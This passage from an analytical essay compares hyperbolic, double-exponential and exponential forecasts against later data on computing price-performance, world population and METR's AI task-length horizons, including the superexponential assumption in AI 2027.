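| MIPS | 2006 at the latest | fastest TOP500 machine, to 2026 | 1.0 year before 2013, 2.2 years after | no, 64-bit FLOP/s | lengthened |
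| Information per dollar | 2006 at the latest | disk prices, to 2014 | roughly constant until 2011, then almost no growth | yes | interrupted, too short to judge |
| Information per unit of volume | 2006 at the latest | disks and flash, measured by volume | not established | only if converted from bits per area | open |
| Kilobits per second | 2006 at the latest | commercial cables, with one fixed definition of a cable | not established | yes, with that definition | open |
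| Kilobits per second per kilometre per dollar | 2006 at the latest | commercial cables with comparable prices | not established | depends on how length was treated | open |
| DRAM capacity per chip | not fitted | textbook figures, to 2010 | 1.5 years before 1998, then 2, then 4 | not applicable | lengthened |

Of the five fitted measures, information per dollar offers the fairest test, because the later disk prices use the original unit and continue the original data. The test needs prices from after 2014, including flash prices whenever flash is the cheapest option. Storage density and kilobits per second could also be tested fairly if an analyst settled the definitions first. The cost of transmission is much harder to follow because prices are missing.

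Raw speed has the longest later record, but it gives only an indirect test. The TOP500 shows that doubling times lengthened when the hyperbola required them to shrink, but it cannot be used to measure how far actual speeds ended up from the fitted curve, because FLOP/s and MIPS do not convert exactly. The hyperbola could still hold if MIPS kept accelerating while growth in FLOP/s slowed, which is possible in principle but unlikely after clock speeds stopped rising.

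## Later records of computing per dollar

More later data exist for MIPS per dollar than for any other measure fitted in 2011. Kurzweil also published a rival curve, with constants, for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys. Anyone can compare his curve with actual prices and test the hyperbola by checking whether doubling times kept shrinking.

### Kurzweil's formula

In the appendix to The Singularity Is Near, Kurzweil fitted twentieth-century machines with a double exponential, where S is calculations per second per $1,000:

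log10 S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

Some copies of the formula scramble the exponents, but this reading reproduces Kurzweil's dates. It gives 10^−5 calculations per second per $1,000 for 1900, or about one a day, and 2.5 billion per second for 2000. Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second. He predicted that this would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037, and that $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. These predictions correspond to 10^16, 10^21 and 10^26 calculations per second per $1,000, and the formula gives 10^16.0, 10^21.1 and 10^26.2.

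The doubling time on this curve is 24.6 years divided by (log10 S + 11). It falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023.

In the same appendix, Kurzweil rejected hyperbolic growth because it implies infinite knowledge and because the data matched a double exponential. He based his case for weaker feedback on the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe had valued a network of n users in proportion to n², and a feedback term of that form makes growth reach infinity at a finite time. Kurzweil thought n² was too high, since an internet twice as large is not twice as useful to each person on it. He preferred n log n, which leads to a double exponential.

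A test over twenty years gives nearly the same result whether it uses a hyperbola or Kurzweil's curve. A hyperbola with the same level, growth rate and acceleration as his curve in 2005 has its pole around 2087. For 2026 it gives 1.3 × 10^17 calculations per second per $1,000, compared with 1.1 × 10^17 on his curve.

### What $1,000 bought in 2023 and 2026

For 2023, the formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 operations per second per $1,000. The LessWrong post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists hardware on sale that year. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card did 82.6 trillion operations per second and cost $1,600, which is 5.2 × 10^13 per $1,000. AMD's cheaper RX 7600 reached 8.0 × 10^13. The formula's figure was too high by a factor of about 210 for the first card and 130 for the second.

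These are speeds for 32-bit numbers, although the post's table labels them as 8-bit. One commenter pointed out that the RTX 4090 also has circuits for multiplying blocks of short numbers, which do 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1,321 trillion if half the numbers are zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. At these speeds the shortfall drops to a factor of 26, or 13 if the chip skips zeros. On a logarithmic scale, switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers closes about two-fifths of the gap, and skipping zeros as well brings that to about half.

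An 8-bit operation probably should not count as a full calculation. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, while the five-digit numbers in Nordhaus's standard for manual arithmetic need 17 bits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout to keep the comparison consistent, and under that rule the shorter formats close none of the gap. Shorter formats are also a limited source of gains, because designers can halve the length of a 32-bit number only five times before reaching a single bit.

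Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, has a measure that takes precision into account. In *Chip performance per dollar*, its researchers multiply a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, as Gray did in 1999. Their sales data run to the end of 2025, close enough to compare with the formula's value for 2026. Dividing their figures by a format's length in bits gives the approximate speed at that precision. This assumes that halving the length doubles the speed, which can overstate speeds for the longer formats.

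The table shows calculations per second per $1,000, in 2025 dollars, for two chips. At the end of 2025, more money was being spent on Nvidia's GB300 than on any other chip, and Google's TPU v6e offered the most computing per dollar. The shortfall is the formula's value divided by the chip's figure.

| Length of number | GB300 | Shortfall | TPU v6e | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8.9 × 10^13 | 1,240 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 490 |
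| 8 bits | 1.8 × 10^14 | 620 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 245 |
| 4 bits | 3.6 × 10^14 | 310 | 9.0 × 10^14 | 120 |
| 1 bit | 1.4 × 10^15 | 78 | 3.6 × 10^15 | 31 |

The last row is an extreme case that counts every bit as a separate calculation, and the formula is still too high by a factor of 31 for the better chip. Google made these chips for itself, and Epoch AI priced that chip at what Google paid its manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably have paid more and so got less computing per dollar.

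Inflation makes only a small difference. US consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 2005 and 2025, so if the formula refers to 2005 dollars, each shortfall in the table shrinks by a factor of about 1.7. This reduces the GB300's 4-bit shortfall from a factor of 310 to about 190. With the yearly noise assumed in the worked example (K = 0.3) and thirty past changes, a shortfall of 190 is 2.9 standard errors over 21 years, or 2.1 if shocks are correlated.

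Most of the error comes from the formula's growth rate for 2005, rather than from the acceleration it predicts after that. If computing per dollar had doubled every 1.13 years after 2005, the formula's rate for that year, $1,000 would have bought 1.8 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2026, fifty times the GB300's 4-bit figure. Actual growth after 2005 was therefore well below the rate Kurzweil believed it had already reached.

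A slower exponential with no acceleration would have given a far better forecast than Kurzweil's. In the data that Koh and Magee collected and others later extended, computing per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years on average between 1940 and 2000. At that rate, the formula's value for 2005 grows to 2.5 × 10^14 by 2026, which lies between the GB300's 8-bit and 4-bit figures. The match is partly luck, since it depends on the starting level and on the numerical precision chosen.

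### The dispute on LessWrong

The 2023 post drew the opposite conclusion from much the same hardware. It added the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's chart, described it as on the trend, and put the current doubling time at 0.93 years. The post argued that recent studies had found doubling times of two to three years because they covered only graphics processors (GPUs). It also argued that each type of hardware follows an S-curve, and that when one levels off, the next returns progress to the long-term trend. It predicted that computing would become roughly ten times cheaper by 2030 if growth was exponential, and a thousand times cheaper if the superexponential trend held.

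The RX 7600 is about two powers of ten below Kurzweil's curve, but it can look as if it is on the trend because the curve rises through 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023. This gap is also a problem for the thousandfold forecast. The curve rises only about 260-fold between 2023 and 2030, but hardware starting at the RX 7600's level would have to improve 35,000-fold to reach the curve by 2030.

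One commenter did not understand how the curve produced a thousandfold gain in seven years and asked what a backtest would show. The author replied that he had fitted the curve by eye and meant the number only as a rough order of magnitude. Kurzweil's formula, which he fitted to twentieth-century machines and had published by 2005, already serves as a backtest. It was wrong by a factor of 130 when compared with the RX 7600, which went on sale in 2023.

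Another commenter, who had designed chips and now worked on AI, used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware for a given speed. A hundredfold gain took six years from 1997 to 2003, nine from 2003 to 2012 and eleven from 2012 to 2023. Those intervals give doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. Progress therefore slowed even though the list switches freely between types of hardware, which should not happen if the S-curve argument is right. The data are poor, however. AI Impacts, a group that studies the prospects for AI, calls the list dubious in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). Its researchers spent half an hour trying to confirm the list's 2015 entry and failed. The commenter did not rely on that entry, but many of the others lack good citations too.

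Other objections concerned physical limits. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT log 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A commenter thought that a realistic minimum was over 100kT, because thermal noise would cause errors in a chip that used less. Reversible computing avoids some erasures, but needs more operations and more space. The post's author answered that his curve was about price, which can fall through cheaper manufacturing even if chips stop improving. This is a fair reply, but the thousandfold forecast then depends on manufacturing costs, and he did not estimate how far they could fall. The commenters did not estimate when physical limits would start to slow progress. There was a shortfall in 2023 whether or not these limits had already contributed to it.

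Computing per dollar might also understate technical progress if chips sell for far more than they cost to make. One commenter cited reports that profit made up 80–90% of the price of Nvidia's scarce AI chips, and calculated that selling them near cost would raise computing per dollar about tenfold, to more than 10^15 per $1,000. That would still be only about a tenth of what the formula gives for 2023. The chip designer replied that the manufacturing cost in those reports might leave out testing and packaging, and certainly left out the research needed to develop better chips. He added that AMD, which makes the RX 7600, had earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue, so it had little room to cut prices.

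People have also read this chart both as accelerating growth and as ordinary exponential growth, without any change in method. The investor Steve Jurvetson has published updated versions for years. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), he describes the curve as a double exponential that had held for over a century. In *The Moore's Law update for 128 years* (2024), he describes it as an ordinary exponential and recommends that businesses plan on another twenty years of it. He puts the total gain at a factor of 10^21, an average doubling time of 1.8 years. His chart uses 8-bit speeds for recent AI chips, and its last point is a prediction for 2026.

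### Tuomi's earlier criticism

Ilkka Tuomi disputed the claim of steady exponential progress in 2002 and 2003, soon after Kurzweil first proposed his double exponential. According to the economist Arnold Kling's summary, Tuomi noted that people state Moore's law in several incompatible ways, about transistors per chip or about cost, usually with a doubling time of eighteen months. The data suggested a longer doubling time for every version, perhaps closer to three years. Over twenty years, doubling every eighteen months gives a gain of about 10,000 times, while doubling every three years gives about 100.

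Kurzweil replied with the example of two computers, in a passage quoted by Rieber and her co-author Luke Muehlhauser. In 1967 he had used a machine at MIT that ran at 0.25 MIPS and cost several million dollars, and he had recently bought a 1,000-MIPS machine for $2,000. He wrote that neither machine could have existed if Tuomi was right.

Kurzweil's example suggests that a doubling time of three years was much too slow for computing per dollar over the period it covers. If "several million" means three million, computing per dollar improved about six-million-fold in some 36 years, a doubling every 1.6 years even before adjusting for inflation. Doubling every three years would have given only a 4,000-fold gain. But the example cannot settle Tuomi's main point, that progress had not been exponential in the strict sense, because it compares only two machines and a curve of any shape can pass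 through two points.

### Doubling times since 2000

Rieber and Muehlhauser continued the MIPS-per-dollar series by adding processors up to 2014, taken from hardware review sites, to Koh and Magee's data. They used the same unit and adjusted for inflation. MIPS per dollar doubled about every six years in the 48 years before 1940, every 1.7 years between 1940 and 2000, and every 1.2 years between 2000 and 2014.

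This is the best later evidence for an accelerating curve. From 2000 to 2014, MIPS per dollar grew by 3.5 powers of ten, nearly the 3.8 that Kurzweil's formula predicted, although the level in 2000 was already less than a tenth of his prediction. But Rieber and Muehlhauser described the trend as a continuing exponential. A hyperbola also requires doubling times to fall linearly, and these three do not. They fell by more than four years between the first two periods, whose midpoints are 54 years apart, but by only half a year over the next 37 years. An exponential with a break around 1940 describes this better, which agrees with the 2011 comparison, where the piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola for MIPS per dollar.

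AI Impacts found a marked slowdown at about the time this series ends. The cheapest hardware had been improving tenfold roughly every four years (a doubling time of 1.2 years), but between about 2011 and 2017 it improved at a rate that would take 10 to 16 years for a tenfold gain (a doubling time of three to five years). AI Impacts measured 32-bit FLOP/s and scores on PassMark, a benchmark for ordinary computers, so the units could explain part of the change, but only a small part. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that FLOP/s grow as MIPS to the power 0.89, which lengthens a doubling time of 1.2 years to only about 1.35. AI Impacts also noticed that Rieber and Muehlhauser's own data fell off sharply in the last few years and seemed to include no GPUs.

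Nordhaus extended his series to 2015 using PassMark scores and estimated that computing per dollar had improved by an average of 53% a year since 1940, doubling every 1.6 years. His 2001 estimate for the period since 1940 had been 55%. If the two series are otherwise comparable, computing per dollar grew only about 44% a year in the added years, compared with about 80% in the 1980s and 1990s. If growth were hyperbolic, adding recent years should have raised the average, but it fell slightly. Nordhaus thought chip improvements might have slowed over the last decade, but that parallel computing, cloud services and better software had made up for it in many uses.

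*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) is the fullest continuation of Nordhaus's work. It combines processor prices with scores on the SPEC benchmarks, which are based on real applications, to estimate separate rates of progress for 2000–2005, 2005–2015 and 2015–2022. SPEC reports both how fast a system finishes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. The table below uses the second score because it gives more credit for extra cores and improved faster. Even by that measure, the doubling time for ordinary processors rose from 1.2 years in the first period to nearly three in the second and about six or seven in the third.

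Coyle and Hampton write that the decline in the cost of computing began to slow only in the mid-2010s, but their own estimates show it slowing significantly after 2005 on three of the four benchmarks. Growth in the number of tasks completed, before dividing by price, did not slow until about 2015.

GPUs improved faster than ordinary processors after 2006, but their improvement also slowed after 2015. To combine the two, Coyle and Hampton had to guess how much of the world's computing ran on GPUs. Their highest guess was half by 2022. Under that guess, the doubling time was 1.5 years before 2005, 3.3 years over the next decade and 3.6 years after that, so the switch to GPUs softened the slowdown but didn't prevent it.

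| Period | Hardware and measure | Source | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–2000 | best machines, MIPS | Rieber | 1.7 |
| 2000–2014 | best processors, MIPS | Rieber | 1.2 |
| 2000–2005 | processors, SPEC tasks completed | Coyle and Hampton | 1.2 |
| 2005–2015 | processors, SPEC tasks completed | Coyle and Hampton | 2.8–2.9 |
| 2015–2022 | processors, SPEC tasks completed | Coyle and Hampton | 5.9–7.2 |
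| 2006–2015 | GPUs, 32-bit FLOP/s | Coyle and Hampton | 2.1 |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs, 32-bit FLOP/s | Coyle and Hampton | 3.7 |
| 2011–2017 | cheapest hardware, 32-bit FLOP/s or PassMark | AI Impacts | 3.0–4.8 |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips, operations × bits | Epoch AI | 1.7 |

The sources disagree most about the decade after 2005. Rieber and Muehlhauser looked for the best processors and used their MIPS ratings, while Coyle and Hampton averaged over many systems, mostly servers, running real programs. The average can improve more slowly even if the best processors keep improving at the same rate, and a chip's MIPS rating can rise faster than the useful work it does. One can therefore argue that doubling times, measured in the original unit, had not lengthened by 2014. But that leaves only eight years of data after the end of Koh and Magee's series, too few to show that a hyperbola fits better than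 an exponential.

Tuomi's doubling time of about three years was wrong for the decades before he wrote, but it fits the figures for GPUs and the cheapest hardware from 2011 to 2022.

Growth has since picked up. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave this rate in November 2026. Computing per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years with only one such change of generation are too few to establish a trend. The average also rises when buyers move to better chips, even if the best chip available has not improved.

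The doubling time is also about 1.7 years over a longer period. The GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. Epoch AI's measure does not adjust for the use of shorter numbers. With that adjustment, the gain would be up to four times larger, since the P100's fastest format has 16 bits and the GB300's has four. The doubling time would then be about 1.25 years, no shorter than the 1.2 years that Rieber and Muehlhauser's data show for 2000 to 2014. It should have fallen to about 0.86 years by 2025 on the hyperbola that matches Kurzweil's curve in 2005.

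Growth in computing per dollar has recovered from a slowdown before, as defenders of an accelerating trend can point out. By Nordhaus's earlier estimates, computing per dollar improved by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, then by around 80% a year in the next two decades. A repeat is possible, and the last three years might be the start of one. But a return to the old rate would not bring computing per dollar back up to the fitted curve. Hardware would also have to make up the shortfall since 2005, and the level predicted by Kurzweil's formula doubles every ten or eleven months.

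The S-curve argument holds only if the next type of hardware improves faster than the last one did at its best. GPUs improved more slowly, doubling in performance per dollar every 2.1 years between 2006 and 2015, while ordinary processors had been doubling every 1.2 to 1.5 years just before 2006. AI chips have improved faster than GPUs did in the years after 2015, but on a measure that counts bits as well as operations.

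The unit is also changing again. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a new index for comparing hardware that runs finished AI models. The index includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, and may well describe more accurately what buyers get. Someone would have to score older machines the same way before the index could be used to extend the old record.

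## Two hyperbolas whose dates have passed: world population and AI task length

The hyperbola that Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted to world population in 1960 reached its pole in November 2026. Their formula for the number of people alive at date t was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The date 2026.87 is Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but the constants came from a real fit to the population estimates then available. The usual explanation for such a curve is feedback. More people make more discoveries, the discoveries raise the food supply, and the extra food supports more people.

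### World population since 1960

The table compares the formula with United Nations mid-year estimates (the last is a projection). The growth columns give the average yearly rate since the row above.

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Actual ÷ curve | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 1.07 | | |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 1.12 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
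| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 1.04 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 0.88 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 0.28 | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 | 0.02 | 47% | 0.8% |

Population stayed ahead of the curve for more than thirty years. James Serrin noted that it was ahead in 1975, as did Stuart Umpleby in 1987 and 1990. It fell below the curve around 1993, and was half the curve's value by 2014 and a tenth of it in 2024. Von Foerster and colleagues put a margin of 5.5 years on their date, but moving the pole to 2032 and keeping the other constants still gives 31 billion people for 2026, nearly four times the actual number.

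The failure was visible earlier in the growth rate, which fell below the curve's rate around 1975, some eighteen years before population itself fell below the curve. On the curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left to the pole, so it should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. According to current estimates, the actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s (Johansen and Sornette, using older estimates, put the peak in 1970).

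The delay arises because the size of a population reflects all its earlier growth. By 1975, fast growth had put population 12% above the curve, and slower growth took almost two decades to bring it back down to the curve. Anyone who waited to reject the curve until population fell to a tenth of the curve's value could not have done so until 2024, about fifty years after the growth rate fell below the curve's.

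Growth rates can give false alarms too. World population growth slowed sharply during the Chinese famine of 1959–61 and then rebounded to its highest rate on record, so a single year's figure would have been misleading. Technology records are also far noisier than population counts. In the worked example with a pole thirty years away, growth rates are only slightly better than levels for distinguishing the hyperbola from the exponential. Comparing growth between the tenth and fifteenth years separates the two curves by 1.7 standard errors, and comparing levels in the fifteenth year separates them by 1.4.

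*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* repeats the 1960 fit with data up to 2023. It concludes that current data essentially confirm the hyperbolic pattern, with a pole in 2030, and that population left the curve after 2000. Its constants suggest an earlier departure. They give 3.1 billion people for 1950, when there were about 2.5 billion, and 8.5 billion for 2000, which is 38% too many. The paper's smoothed version of the curve, which avoids the pole, fits these years better and predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations figure for 2026 is already higher, although the paper used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

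The paper also finds that no single hyperbola fits all of history, although Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed one did. World population is the standard example of hyperbolic growth, but it seems to have had a break around 1693, when the yearly increase roughly quadrupled. The paper attributes this to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels.

*The World Population Singularity* attributes the slowdown in growth to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield farming in the decades after 1950. More food contributed to better public health, education and incomes. Fewer children died, and parents chose to have fewer children. Doubling times, which had been falling linearly, began to rise. If this is right, the feedback stopped because extra food no longer led to extra people, and physical limits played little part. Someone watching birth rates could have seen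 this decades before 2026.

### A hyperbola for AI task length

In August 2025 a blogger fitted hyperbolas to a much shorter record, the length of tasks that AI models can complete. One of the hyperbolas had its pole on 15 November 2026, two days after von Foerster's.

The record comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which tends to fall as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes much sooner. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025),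 which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

The blogger's formula for the time horizon H was

H = C/(T − t)^q

where T is the pole date and C is a constant. The exponent q is the same as 1/|λ| in the hyperbola fitted to the computing records. The blogger chose several values of q and estimated the pole date for each.

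| q | Pole date | Time from one-month tasks to the pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The fit kept improving as q rose to about 40, where a hyperbola is almost an exponential. The blogger nevertheless thought that q should be no higher than 3, because such exponents are usually small in physics and because the blogger assumed that a model able to do a month-long task would be within a few months of doing tasks of any length. The early pole dates therefore depended more on these two assumptions than on METR's data.

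The original post also claimed that the hyperbolas fitted better than an exponential, with a total squared error of 0.21 for q = 2 against 1.29 for the exponential. A reader who checked the code found that this comparison was invalid. The blogger had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then measured both errors on the horizons. A fit to logarithms gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, so it can miss the largest horizons by a lot, and those dominate the squared error. When the reader fitted the exponential to the horizons too, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted to logarithms.

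The blogger accepted the correction and added it to the top of the post. The reader also warned against extrapolating the exponential far ahead. A double exponential looked almost identical over the same data and predicted much faster growth, while an S-shaped curve had a smaller error and predicted much slower growth.

### What later models did

An exponential that fits the past better won't necessarily forecast better. We can calculate C from the time between the q = 3 curve reaching one-month tasks (167 hours of work) and reaching its pole, then use C to calculate the curve's predictions for models released after the fit. The exponential below is the reader's corrected version, which doubles every 4.5 months. All times below are in hours.

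| Model | Date | Hyperbola, q = 3 | Exponential | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (last model fitted) | August 2025 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.8, later 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 5.6 | about 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | about 20 | about 7.5 | at least 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 584 | 16 | about 40 (a working week) |

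Until the spring of 2026, the hyperbola was the better forecast. It was within about 5% of METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 and within 20% for Opus 4.6, while the exponential was too low every time. Someone who had stopped the test in May could have reported success, much as Umpleby could in 1990.

By September the hyperbola was too high by a factor of about 15, and the exponential was too low by a factor of 2.5. The hyperbola predicted that models would manage month-long tasks by the end of July, and its doubling time had shrunk to 17 days when Astra came out.

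The figure for Astra is less certain than the others. It comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information and adds that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. METR published the underlying results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. But the figure would have to be far too low for Astra to fit the hyperbola, which requires it to be capable of tasks that take three and a half months of work rather than one week.

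METR changed its set of tasks twice during this period, and the first change affects the comparison. The blogger's data came from the original set. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger one, which raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320. The estimates for some older models rose by more. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, but *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists it at 3 hours. Raising both curves by a third to match GPT-5's increase makes the exponential closer for Opus 4.5 and leaves the hyperbola closer for Opus 4.6, so the hyperbola loses most of its early lead. The second change, in November, added tasks estimated to take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

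The margins of error are also wide. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says that earlier intervals had typically extended by about a factor of two in each direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Both curves fall within both intervals.

The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the models to fail. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it cannot. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set, so the results put only a loose upper limit on the estimate. The longest tasks also had the least reliable lengths. In a comment on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the record, a statistician who works with METR said that people had completed about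 five of the thirty longest tasks. The lengths of the others were estimates. When METR added Mythos Preview to its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The hyperbola reached that limit of 16 hours in the middle of March 2026, when the exponential stood at about seven. The two curves had only just begun to differ by more than a factor of two, the usual error in METR's estimates, and from then on the hyperbola's predictions were too high for METR to measure. For the same reason, METR could not have refuted the q = 2 curve shortly before its pole. In early April that curve predicted a horizon of about 200 hours, which is consistent with a measurement of "at least 16".

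Results from the later models rule out a pole in 2025 or 2026, but not a later one. The q = 5 curve from the same post, with its pole in December 2027, gives 4.4 hours for Opus 4.5, 7.4 for Opus 4.6, 12 for Mythos Preview and 48 for Astra. It comes closer to the Astra figure than either curve in the table. An exponential that starts at three hours for GPT-5 and doubles every 3.6 months does about as well, giving 6, 9.5, 14 and 36 hours for the same four models, although its doubling time was not known until these results were in. The two curves differ by only a third for September 2026, but for September 2027 the exponential gives about 360 hours and the hyperbola more than 100,000.

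### The superexponential assumption in AI 2027

A larger dispute about the same record concerns AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. They extended METR's trend with a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into 40 months. The doubling time falls by one month for every ten months that pass, so the curve is a hyperbola, with q of about 6.6.

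The starting horizon doesn't affect that sum, so a model that can do one-minute tasks and one that can do one-hour tasks would reach infinity on the same date if their doubling times were the same. The pole date depends only on the first doubling time and the assumed 10%, and the 10% is hard to estimate from a short record.

One argument for the assumption is that people seem able to handle tasks of almost any length, so a model that matched them should eventually have an unlimited horizon, which an exponential never reaches. Shrinking doubling times also support the assumption. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and the 3.6 months that Faisal reports would be about 110 days. Cotra's experience also supports it. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon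 of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, and she raised this to 24 hours in her January forecast. Astra's horizon of a working week is at the top of the 15 to 40 hours she considered likely.

Yet a single break, from one exponential before 2024 to a steeper one after it, would also produce all of this. According to the reanalysis of METR's record, there is a well-known kink at about that time, and two straight lines on a logarithmic chart fit the original data visibly better than one.

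Statistical comparisons of the curves have given different answers, partly because they include different AI models. METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential fits for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found the exponential much better. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose scores were partly guesswork, and finds almost no difference between the exponential and the hyperbola. Their Akaike weights, which divide the support between the curves so that the shares add up to 1, are 0.55 and 0.45. In the reanalysis, four shapes, including one that accelerates and one that levels off, fitted equally well. When the reanalysis fitted a curve with a pole, the data hardly moved the estimated pole date from the range the analyst had assumed at the start.

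*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also explains what an infinite horizon would mean. This matters because a task length, unlike a population, can be infinite without breaking any physical law. In METR's model, the log-odds of success on a task of length L are a − b log L, where a and b are constants for each AI model. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, so log L = a/b. It becomes infinite only if b falls to zero, which would mean the AI model does as well on year-long tasks as on short ones, something even people don't do.

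The post therefore proposes another measure, the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. If a′ and b′ are the testers' values of a and b, this horizon is at log L = (a − a′)/(b − b′), which becomes infinite as soon as the model's success rate declines no faster than theirs. For this measure, the hyperbola gets an Akaike weight of 0.99, and its pole was on 2 September 2026. An addendum suggests that Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up with the testers' rate of decline by November 2025. But a model can pass this pole without being able to do long tasks reliably, because the testers' own fitted success rate was 22% for 16-hour tasks and about 3% for month-long ones. METR itself thinks the testers had too little incentive to finish.

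AI 2027's own curve forecast the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, and it was soon above the measured results. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against the curve, which showed four hours for the end of 2025. The reader was right about that year, since METR's 80% figure for what was probably Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the curve's value. These figures depend heavily on the method. The reanalysis puts the same model at about 110 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty and about five minutes on tasks picked at random, but all of these estimates are below four hours.

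*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, argues that the gap is even wider for real work and is growing. Much of its evidence comes from inside OpenAI. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. If success declines with length as METR assumes, these figures imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The October horizon is far below the working week that METR's tasks suggest, and the growth is no faster than the ordinary exponential fitted in 2025.

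METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which partly explains the difference. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Another METR report from November 2026 has persuaded some people that AI 2027 was too cautious. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes this as several months ahead of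 the AI 2027 scenario.

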